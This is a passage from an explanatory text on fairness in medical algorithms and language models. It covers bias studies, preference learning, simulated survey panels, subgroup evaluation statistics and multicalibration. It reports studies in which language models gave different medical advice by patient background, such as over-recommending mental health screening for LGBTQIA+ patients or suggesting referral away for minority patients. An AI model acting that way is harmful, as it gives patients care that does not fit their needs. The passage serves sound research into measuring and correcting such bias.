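The case for a race term is weakest when doctors can measure what race stands in for. Multiplying a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 1.159 to account for muscle that nobody has measured is hard to justify when a cystatin C test is available. The extra test costs money, but a hospital could reserve it for patients whose estimates are close to a threshold for a transplant or a drug. There is not yet a complete substitute for race in predicting whether bowel cancer will return, and Khor and colleagues defend including it as a practical,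 short-term measure. Even then, a doctor should be free to depart from the score when a patient has better evidence, such as hospital letters showing that both a parent and a brother had the disease.

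## When a language model's answers should differ between groups

A developer who decides that a kidney formula should not use race can delete the race term, but a language model has no such term to delete. If a patient's race, sex or income appears in its input, that detail may change the answer by an amount nobody chose. Developers also train one model on text from many countries and communities, then offer it to users in all of them. The most common answer is wrong for some of those users, so giving everyone the same answer can also be a mistake.

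### How a common answer becomes the only answer

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it gives every possible continuation a probability, and training raises the probabilities of the continuations that occur in the training text. Suppose 60% of the passages that answer a medical question recommend treatment X and 40% recommend treatment Y. The model that best fits this text gives X a probability of 60% and Y 40%.

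A user usually wants one answer. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, every user gets X. Many chatbots instead choose at random according to the model's probabilities, which developers can adjust with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Users then get X 60% of the time when *T* is 1, 69% when it is 0.5 and 88% when it is 0.2.

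This may be one reason why minorities sometimes disappear from a model's output. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, asked three Chinese models to invent patients for medical students to practise on. About 10% of people with high blood pressure in China belong to ethnic minorities. None of Baichuan's patients with the condition did, compared with 1.5% of Ernie's and 20% of Qwen's. The researchers ran Baichuan at the lowest temperature (0.30) and Qwen at the highest (0.85), which fits this explanation. But the models differ in many other ways, and temperature cannot explain why Qwen's share of minority patients was twice the real one.

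How often something appears in text can also differ from how often it happens. Suppose 500 gay patients visit a hospital, 100 of them about their mental health and 400 about something else. Doctors note sexual orientation in 90 of the mental health visits, where it may seem relevant, and in only 20 of the others. Of the 110 records that mention a patient is gay, 82% concern mental health, although only 20% of the gay patients' visits did. A model trained on these records could learn the 82% figure perfectly and still greatly overestimate how often gay patients visit about their mental health.

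The right answer may also depend on the country. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two otherwise identical ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. When one child lived in a city and the other in the countryside, the Western models tended to choose the rural child and the Chinese models the urban one, even though every question was in English. Either answer can be correct, because the risk is higher for rural children in some countries and for urban children in others, and the question didn't name a country. A chatbot would have served a parent better by asking which country the family lived in than by guessing.

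### One thousand emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how such details affect medical advice. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

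The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, they were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as the cases called for.

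Some of these differences could have a medical reason, but only if the description adds something about the patient's condition or circumstances that the notes don't already contain, and the recommendation is a sensible response to it. Homelessness can meet both conditions. Someone who sleeps in a shelter may be unable to rest or keep a wound clean, so a doctor might reasonably admit that patient and send another one home. It's much harder to see why homelessness would call for a more invasive procedure.

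Income is a weaker reason for answers to differ, because a scan shows the same thing whatever the patient earns. A doctor may have to consider the bill, but can explain the cost and let the patient decide, whereas a recommendation of "no further testing" doesn't tell the patient there is a choice. Comparing the recommendations for rich and poor patients does not by itself show which patients got the wrong advice. The models may have recommended unnecessary scans for rich patients, failed to recommend necessary ones for poor patients, or both.

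Mental health is the most instructive case because the generalisation behind it may be true. Suppose 20% of gay patients and 10% of other patients would benefit from an assessment, and nothing else in the notes helps predict who would. A model that recommends an assessment whenever the probability of benefit exceeds 15% will recommend one for every gay patient and nobody else, whereas recommendations in proportion to need would be only twice as common for gay patients. Even if 15% is a reasonable threshold, four out of five gay patients will get an assessment they don't need, for a reason unrelated to why they came in. A doctor could ask everyone two short screening questions instead.

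Sex and ancestry sometimes directly affect what medical advice is appropriate. A doctor may need to know whether a young woman is pregnant before ordering a CT scan of her abdomen. Sickle cell disease is more common in people of African descent, which can make it a more likely cause of severe pain in these patients. A model that ignored these facts would give every patient the same advice, which would be worse for some of them.

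### Later studies disagree about race and sex

Newer models have not consistently removed these differences. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, compared with 41–73% for comparable groups under GPT-4o. A difference in average need cannot justify a 100% rate unless every such patient needs screening, whatever brought them to the hospital.

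Effects were smaller in a study of stomach and bowel complaints. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 cases and compared their answers for each patient description with their answers when no background was given. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman, 1.49 times for a patient with a low income and 1.63 times for a homeless Black patient. If 40% of patients with no stated background got a referral, an odds ratio of 1.50 would mean that 50% of the comparison group did. A language model wrote the cases, but two senior doctors reviewed them.

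In China, Liu and colleagues found that models more often suggested sending patients to another hospital if they belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or lacked insurance. The researchers interpreted this as a possible refusal to treat. A patient's income or insurance might justify a referral to a hospital they can afford, but their ethnicity does not. Changing the patient's background also changed how highly the models ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of 19 cases, though no group consistently did worse.

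The results for race and sex conflict most. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) changed the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases and asked five models how urgent each was. The score changed in 9.9% of pairs for one model and 43.8% for another. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version less urgent about twice as often as the male version. Two other models were close to even, and one slightly disadvantaged men. Yet DeepSeek's scores were almost equally well calibrated for both sexes against actual hospital admissions. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other because calibration compares real women with real men, whereas the swap changes only the gender and name attached to the same symptoms.

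The same researchers got a quite different result for pain in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 56 written cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons by race and sex remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. All the differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that remained significant under a weaker correction favoured Black patients. The opioid results were less certain, and the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in the six cases written for the study.

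These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the question and on how the patient is described. Young and Matthews cite an emergency study in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority but race, language and insurance did not. Models from different years and companies also behave differently. In the pain study, the choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more than the patient's identity did. For a white man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%, yet a hospital that checked only for racial differences could approve either model.

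Researchers also disagree about whether asking a model to reason step by step helps. In the triage study, it increased the number of changed scores for four of the five models. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three models on 286 cases and found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups under basic instructions, but none with step-by-step reasoning. The first study counted changed scores, while the second compared accuracy. If changing the patient's sex turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though 40 diagnoses have changed.

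### When the same answer for everyone is wrong

Most of these studies count any unexplained difference as a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach has become too common in evaluating language models. Of the 37 fairness tests they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically. A model that treated men and women identically would fail an easy question about American law, which requires only men to register for a military draft.

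Wang, Phan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. Descriptive questions concern facts, such as which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum because of persecution in a given country. Normative questions depend on values, such as whether it is more harmful to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than that an atheist is. Correlation tests measure associations, for example by asking a model to complete "The woman worked as..." and "The man worked as...". They left correlation tests out of their benchmark because the prompt does not specify whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

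The benchmark has 16,000 questions, divided equally among four descriptive and four normative parts. In each part, half the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them alike. One legal question asks which head covering an employee may be forbidden to wear in a shop with a no-hats rule. The correct answer is a baseball cap, because employers must make reasonable allowance for a hijab.

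The benchmark uses two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the "different" questions on which the model correctly identifies the difference. Contextual awareness asks how often the model is right to distinguish at all:

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{differences correctly identified}}{\text{differences correctly identified} + \text{differences wrongly asserted}}.$$

The denominator counts wrong distinctions only on questions where the groups should be treated alike. Both scores are necessary. For example, a developer might add an instruction to avoid bias, after which the model distinguishes between groups less often.

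| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 1,000 "different" questions | 600 | 300 |
| Correct on 1,000 "same" questions | 800 | 950 |
| Difference awareness | 60% | 30% |
| Contextual awareness | 75% | 86% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 62.5% |

A fairness test with only "same" questions would show an improvement from 80% to 95%, although the model now gets more questions wrong overall.

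Wang, Phan and colleagues tried four published instructions for reducing bias on three large models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would change its answer to say that neither sex was. The instructions all encourage identical treatment, so they suppress true distinctions along with prejudiced ones. The exception was the asylum questions, perhaps because a model told to avoid bias would grant one group's claim rather than deny both.

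Of the ten models in the study, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so general gains in capability did not seem to be enough. Two models that scored at least 95% on established fairness tests rarely scored above 75% on the new tests. All ten models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The descriptive half of the benchmark is the stronger evidence that treating groups identically can be an error, because its questions have answers that can be looked up. The normative half includes questions about affirmative action and who may wear a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party. Someone who rejects the values behind those questions will see a low score as disagreement rather than error, and the researchers let users choose which parts to apply. The researchers leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently, so the benchmark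 cannot show whether a model's answers account for sex or ancestry when they matter to a diagnosis.

Quick remedies for bias in medicine seem to call for caution. UCSF reports that instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o in the 1,000-patient study. A developer would still need to check whether the instructions had removed only unjustified differences, or also justified ones, such as asking about pregnancy before a scan.

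### What one reward leaves out

The draft and the hijab have correct answers. Many questions people put to a chatbot do not, and developers settle those partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

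where *r* is an answer's score. If people choose A 70% of the time, the gap that fits best is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

This number is an accurate summary of the votes, but very different populations produce it.

| The people comparing the answers | Share of votes for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 70% | 0.85 |
| Everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 70% of the time | 70% | 0.85 |
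| 70% slightly prefer A and 30% would be badly hurt by it | 70% | 0.85 |

In the last row, suppose A is worth 1 unit more than B to each of 70 people and 5 units less to each of the other 30. A is then worth 80 units less than B in total, but the reward model still scores A higher. More votes of the same kind would only make the 0.85 estimate more precise.

The next stage of training can make the chatbot give the preferred answer almost every time. Developers adjust the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, the best solution multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score. A smaller β allows larger changes. If A and B start out equally likely, the chatbot will choose A 70% of the time when β is 1, 84% when it is 0.5 and 99.98% when it is 0.1. In that last case, the 30% of people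 who prefer B almost never see it.

Researchers call the missing information "hidden context". It includes anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who they are or what they were trying to judge. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that ordinary preference learning combines these people's preferences in the same way as a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B always beats C, while A beats C only 55% of the time. Overall, B wins 72.5% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, so the reward model ranks B highest, although it would have ranked A highest if developers had left out C.

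B may be a good compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on which other answers the developers happened to include, and they may not realise that their method works like an election. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree, though it does not show what a particular user wants.

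The people whose preferences count may also differ from those who use the model. Kutzner and colleagues cite a 2026 review which found that after models are trained to follow instructions, they lean further towards the views of liberal, richer and better-educated people. So a developer who wants a chatbot to reflect ordinary opinion cannot assume that preference training will help.

### Alternatives to a single answer, and the case against tailoring

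Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to build models that can serve people with different values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three versions in 2024. A model can set out the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population does.

Matching a population's proportions serves individual users poorly, even though it sounds the most democratic. In the earlier example of users who ask whether to take a job abroad while their parents grow old, 70% prefer an answer that puts the career first. If the chatbot gives that answer to a random 70% of users and the other answer to the rest, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of users get the answer they prefer. Always giving the career answer would satisfy 70%. Random variation makes more sense when the model stands in for a population,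 as in a survey.

Setting out both considerations suits this question better because the user has time to think, but it works much less well in an emergency. It can also mislead when the disagreement is unreasonable, for instance if a chatbot presents the claim that vaccines cause autism as one view among several.

Developers could instead tailor the answer to the user's group. Suppose 60% of users belong to group X, where 90% put their careers first, and 40% belong to group Y, where 40% do. Giving X the career answer and Y the parents answer raises the share of satisfied users from 70% to 78%. But the 16% of all users who belong to Y and put their careers first no longer get the answer they prefer, because of what other people in their group want. A young woman from a traditional community who is wondering whether she may leave could reasonably object to a chatbot that assumes she should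 stay.

This is essentially the same complaint the women of Los Angeles made, except that a user can tell a chatbot what she values, while no woman could tell the pension fund how long she would live. By asking each user a short question, the chatbot could serve both her and the neighbour who wants to stay. When a user volunteers her background and asks for advice that fits it, such as how to manage diabetes medicine while fasting for Ramadan, it would be a mistake to ignore that background.

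A chatbot that tailors its answers without being asked may also guess a user's group wrongly from a name or a way of writing, and the user may never learn that other people get different advice. It is also hard to write an instruction that makes a model distinguish between groups only when it should. When Wang, Phan and colleagues encouraged models to notice differences between groups, difference awareness improved but contextual awareness got worse, so the models also distinguished more often where they should not have.

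Asking users for their preferences has drawbacks too. People tire of questions, and some don't know what they want until they see an answer. The model still needs a sensible default for them, and the developer has to justify it with some reason other than that 70% of other people preferred it.

### Simulated survey respondents

A model used to simulate a survey is supposed to reproduce disagreement, unlike one used in a consultation. Companies now sell panels of simulated respondents, which are language models that answer as if they were people of a certain age, sex, income and so on. As in the earlier example of the divided town, such a panel can match the population's average and still be wrong about every group in it.

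Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company in this business, give three reasons for this. A model may have learned a national result from published polls without learning how groups differ. Its training data may contain little text by older people, poorer people or speakers of less common languages. Developers also train models to be knowledgeable and helpful, which makes the models bad at imitating someone who has never heard of a scheme or cannot work out how to apply.

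The last reason can affect policy. Suppose an electricity company wants to know how many drivers would charge their cars at night for a lower price. In reality, 40% of homeowners with a charger would switch, and 10% of tenants without one would. If the groups are equally large, 25% would switch overall. A simulated panel in which 25% of each group switches would give the right total. But a company relying on it would expect two and a half times as many tenants to benefit as would, and might think the lower night price is fair to them.

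Simulated groups also contain too little disagreement. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated answers with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and finds less variation than among real people on every question. The simulated samples kept about 24% of the human variance, so their standard deviation was roughly half as large. A simulation like this can get the average right and still leave out most people with strong opinions. If real opinions on a ten-point scale follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, about 7% of people score above 8. With the same mean and 24% of that variance, about 0.1% do.

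The simulated samples lost less variance on some subjects. On homosexuality, which the paper describes as a live moral division in Singapore, they kept about two thirds of the variance. Models may reproduce a disagreement better when people have written a lot about it.

When a survey lets people tick several options, there can be some that no simulated respondent chooses, as *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes. Its panels used only four facts about each person, much less information than simulations built on long interviews use. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) checks simulated respondents individually as well as in total, because the totals can match even when the range of answers has narrowed.

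A small human survey can correct some of these errors. Suppose a company uses a simulated panel to estimate that 60% of tenants would switch tariff. It then interviews 200 real tenants and finds that 35% would switch, whereas the model had predicted 58% for the same people. Subtracting this 23-point error from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 37%. Kutzner and colleagues cite a study in which population estimates from simulation alone had biases of 24–86%, and correction with a small human sample reduced these to below 5%.

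The correction has to be made within each group, which requires enough real people from each. With 30 tenants, the margin of error on a result near 50% is about 18 points either way. Companies most want to simulate groups that are hard to recruit, and these often have the fewest human answers to check against. The method also corrects only the totals. If the company then asks its simulated tenants why they would switch, the answers will still come from a panel in which far too many say they would.

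## Testing a model on groups known in advance

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's results separately for each subgroup. The tester chooses the groups and the measures that suit the decision, estimates those measures and their uncertainty in each group, and compares the results. A hospital, for example, can tell how well a model works for one group of patients only if it has data on enough of them. The arithmetic is easy, but a poor choice at any step can hide a real difference between groups or show one that doesn't exist.

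### Who chooses the groups

Many researchers begin with the groups that discrimination law protects. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic traits, usually sex, race or age. Only 19% used social or economic circumstances such as insurance, 14% used clinical conditions, and 5% used features of the hospital or its equipment. None examined disability or limited English proficiency.

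Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. The interviewees named 11 groups that the tools might serve badly, including those in the table.

| Tool | What it predicts | Groups that worried the interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Whether a repeated laboratory test will show no change, so that doctors can skip it | Patients on blood thinners, chemotherapy or dialysis |
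| HeartRead | Whether a patient's heart tracing suggests a rare thickening of the heart muscle | Young Black athletes |
| SendOff | Whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English, unstable housing or no insurance |

Most of these concerns depend on medical knowledge. A patient who has just had a bleed and is restarting blood thinners needs several more days of tests, even if the last few results were stable. Some heart tracings that suggest disease in a person of Northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. One doctor worried about LabAlert's effect on dialysis patients but couldn't think of a way it would disadvantage racial minorities, so a check by race alone might have found nothing.

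The interviews took place at a single institution, and most of the concerns were suspicions that nobody had yet measured, but they are still a good guide to where to look for problems. Testing the model would not settle all of them. For example, patients who cannot read their discharge instructions may end up back in hospital even if SendOff predicts their risk perfectly.

### Combinations of traits

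A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, and still fail Black women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) illustrates this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men. The paper proposes that developers publish a short document with each model, reporting its results for groups defined by single traits and by combinations of them.

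The table shows how this can happen with accuracy, assuming that the four groups are the same size.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| White | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Both | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A model can perform well on each group tested separately but poorly on a combination of them, which Michael Kearns and colleagues call "fairness gerrymandering". Testing every combination would expose this, but the number of combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four types of insurance make 200 groups, so a test set of 10,000 people has an average of 50 in each.

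Minorities are also more likely to be in the smallest groups. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in a standard income dataset into groups whose members had identical recorded characteristics. They found that 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

### Measures that suit the decision

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) chooses the measure based on what happens after each kind of error. When a model is used to decide who gets extra support after leaving hospital, it prioritizes missed cases, because a false alarm mostly wastes resources. It also prioritizes missed cases for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but compares groups at a fixed rate of alarms, because too many false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones. When doctors use a predicted risk of death to discuss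 treatment with families, the number itself matters, so it prioritizes calibration.

As in the COMPAS dispute, a measure can differ between groups just because their base rates differ. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found that the accuracy of a model that classifies skin lesions differed significantly between groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others. The AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, did not differ significantly.

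Their chest X-ray model also had no significant differences in AUC between racial groups, but it wrongly classified sick patients as healthy at different rates. The same cutoff produced a different balance of errors in each group. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have missed this gap, which affects patients, but without the AUC they might have rebuilt the model when the cutoff was the likelier cause.

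### How uncertain the results are

If a model is right for a share *p* of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is ±11 percentage points with 50 people and ±2.5 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in one group and 70% in another. More than half of tests comparing 1,000 people from the first group with 50 from the second would find no statistically significant gap.

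The rate of missed cases is even harder to measure, because only ill people count towards it. If 10 of the 50 people are ill and the model finds eight, the formula gives a margin of ±25 points. If the model finds all ten, the formula fails, because it gives a margin of zero. Sutariya and Petersen use the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples and gives a range of 72% to 100% in that case.

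In very small groups, no result can be conclusive. If a model rejects half of all applicants, four people from the same group would all be rejected by chance 6% of the time, so even four rejections out of four would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be to count as significant for each group size. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and in about 95% when it had 120.

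An audit may find no significant gap only because a group was too small to reveal one. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, error rates differed by 11 points between age groups, but the difference was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 positive cases, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 33 points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such results as unresolved and looking for other kinds of evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how staff make the decision.

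### Testing many groups at once

Suppose a tester checks 20 groups, and the model works equally well for all of them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction to prevent this. For each group, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The smallest of the 20 p-values must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, and the tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. In the comparison of 50 people with 1,000, a gap of about 11 points would be significant in a single test, but it would have to be about 17.5 points to pass the first of 20.

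Roy and colleagues use a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. This suits a hospital deciding what to investigate next, because a false alarm creates some extra work. A regulator about to withdraw a product has more reason to use the stricter correction.

These corrections work only if the tester chooses the groups before seeing the results. Someone who looks through 200 groups and formally tests only the worst has in effect made 200 comparisons. Correction also cannot make up for a study being too small. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports that one heart ultrasound model did better on white patients than on Black or Asian patients, but the difference was not significant even before correction.

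### Borrowing information from other groups

According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), testers usually drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". The alternative is to combine a group's own result with what the other groups suggest. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a method from survey statistics:

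$$\text{estimate} = \gamma \times \text{group's own result} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{prediction from other groups}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}.$$

Here σ² is the variance of the groups' true results around the prediction, and *d* is the sampling variance of the group's own result. Suppose accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of five points around an average of 80%. If a model is right for 70% of a group of 50 people, γ is 0.37 and the combined estimate is 76%. With 1,000 people, γ is 0.92 and the estimate is 71%.

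The combined estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they can hide a group that is unusual. If the true accuracy in the group of 50 is 70%, the combined estimate makes a serious problem look mild. A tester should therefore report the group's own result as well.

Kawano and colleagues found that averaging across groups barely helped on its own. Most of the improvement came from extra information, such as how many earlier models had answered each test question correctly. They also estimated user satisfaction for 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type, using 68,371 chatbot answers that users had rated from 1 to 100 but treating only a tenth of the ratings as known. In the quarter of combinations with the least precise data, 95% intervals based only on a combination's own ratings averaged 15 points wide. Borrowing information, including ratings predicted by a language model,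 reduced the average width to 7 points.

*SureMap* (2024) shows that organisations that buy the same model can also improve their estimates by combining their separate tests of it. But combining results does not fix a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues biased a sample so that answers users had rejected were about twice as likely to enter it, and the resulting error persisted as the sample grew. A hospital that reviews only the cases patients complain about would have the same problem.

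### What a gap means

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. As in the coin example, even the best possible model can do worse for a group whose outcomes are harder to predict.

Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 60 and 75% of older patients, in both group A and group B. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B are under 60, the model's accuracy is 91% in A and 81% in B. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the results to make the groups comparable. If B had the same mix of ages as A, its accuracy would also be 91%.

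The reweighted figure shows that the gap comes from age, but the gap is still harmful because older patients get worse predictions and group B has a larger share of them. The developer now knows to look for better information about older patients, which would help those in both groups.

### Calibration in small groups

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, sorts people into bins by their score and averages the absolute difference between the predicted and actual rates in each bin. Chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel, so the measure is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. If everyone in a bin has a true risk of 30% and a score of 30%, the expected difference is about 11 points with 10 people in the bin and about 1 point with 1,000. A small group will therefore seem to have worse calibration than a large one even when both are equally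 well calibrated. Sutariya and Petersen use a version that corrects for this.

Software can also create false gaps. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, retracts significant calibration gaps between demographic groups that an earlier version of the paper had reported for a detector of faked images. The program had mishandled tied scores. Suppose a detector gives 100 images a score of 50%, and half of them are fake. If the file lists all the real images before the fakes and the program fills ten bins in that order, every bin is either all real or all fake. The program then reports a calibration error of 50 points, although the detector's actual error is zero. After Biswas fixed this, none of the gaps was significant, but the data covered only 70 people, so the analysis could have missed real gaps.

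### Multicalibration

Instead of only measuring calibration in each group, a developer can correct it. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subgroup of a large, overlapping collection at once. Let *f*(*X*) be the score of a person with characteristics *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 otherwise. For each group in the collection, *h*(*X*) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The scores are multicalibrated to within α if

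$$\left|\,E\big[\,h(X)\;\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}\;(Y-f(X))\,\big]\right| \le \alpha$$

for every group *h* and every range of scores *I*. The term in curly brackets counts only people whose score is in that range. The left side is the average error among these people, multiplied by their share of the whole population.

The basic algorithm finds the group and score range with the largest error, shifts those people's scores by their average error, and repeats until no error exceeds α. The screening model from the first section assigns a 68% risk to flagged patients and 3% to everyone else. These risks are about right across all 10,000 patients but wrong within both groups.

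| Group and score | Patients | Ill patients the scores imply | Ill patients in fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 68% | 1,500 | 1,020 | 1,200 | +180 |
| B, 68% | 400 | 272 | 100 | −172 |
| B, 3% | 600 | 18 | 100 | +82 |
| A, 3% | 7,500 | 225 | 150 | −75 |

The largest error is among group A's flagged patients, so the algorithm raises their scores from 68% to 80%. It then lowers the scores of group B's flagged patients from 68% to 25%. If it continues, it raises B's remaining scores to 17% and lowers A's remaining scores to 2%.

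The value of α determines whether the algorithm continues. If α is 0.01, the algorithm allows an error of 100 patients in 10,000 and stops after two rounds. The 600 unflagged patients in group B keep a score of 3%, although their real risk is 17%. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich et al., 2025) avoids this by scaling the tolerance to the chance variation expected in each group. On that scale, B's remaining error counts about 2.4 times as much as A's, although the numbers of patients are similar.

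When groups overlap, correcting one group's scores can make another's less accurate. For example, raising the scores of all women also raises those of older women, which may leave scores for older people too high. The process still ends, because each correction lowers the mean squared error. Shifting the scores of a share *q* of the population by their average error δ lowers it by *q*δ². The algorithm acts only when *q*|δ| exceeds α, so each round lowers the mean squared error by more than α². This error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so there are at most 1/α² rounds.

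Multicalibration therefore improves the fit to the data, unlike methods that equalise results by making one group's predictions worse. But it doesn't give the model any new information. After all four corrections, patients in group B score either 25% or 17%, which barely separates the ill from the well. A hospital that follows up everyone scoring above 50% would follow up nobody in group B and miss all 200 ill patients in the group, compared with 100 before the corrections. At a threshold of 15%, it would follow up the whole group.

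### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) explains that for a limited list of groups, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ labeled records. Roughly, this is because there are about 1/ε distinguishable score levels, and estimating the rate at each to within ε takes about 1/ε² records. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 records, 0.05 takes 8,000 and 0.01 takes a million.

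Larger collections of groups need more records. Okoroafor measures a collection's richness by its VC dimension, *d*, which is roughly the largest number of people that its groups can divide up in every possible way. A method that checks every group needs about 1/ε³ + *d*/ε² records, but checking every group is impossible in practice when the collection is, say, all the groups that a small decision tree could define. Practical methods use an ordinary learning algorithm to search for the group with the largest error. Okoroafor proves that about *d*/ε³ records are enough for such a method, and that it can't use far fewer when *d* is at least about 1/ε. With *d* = 50 and ε = 0.1, and again leaving out constants, this means about 50,000 records, compared with 6,000 for checking every group.

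Okoroafor shows that, for some collections of groups, an efficient method can learn a multicalibrated model, but estimating a given model's multicalibration error is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. A regulator checking someone else's model may therefore have to test a shorter list of groups.

### Multicalibration at Meta

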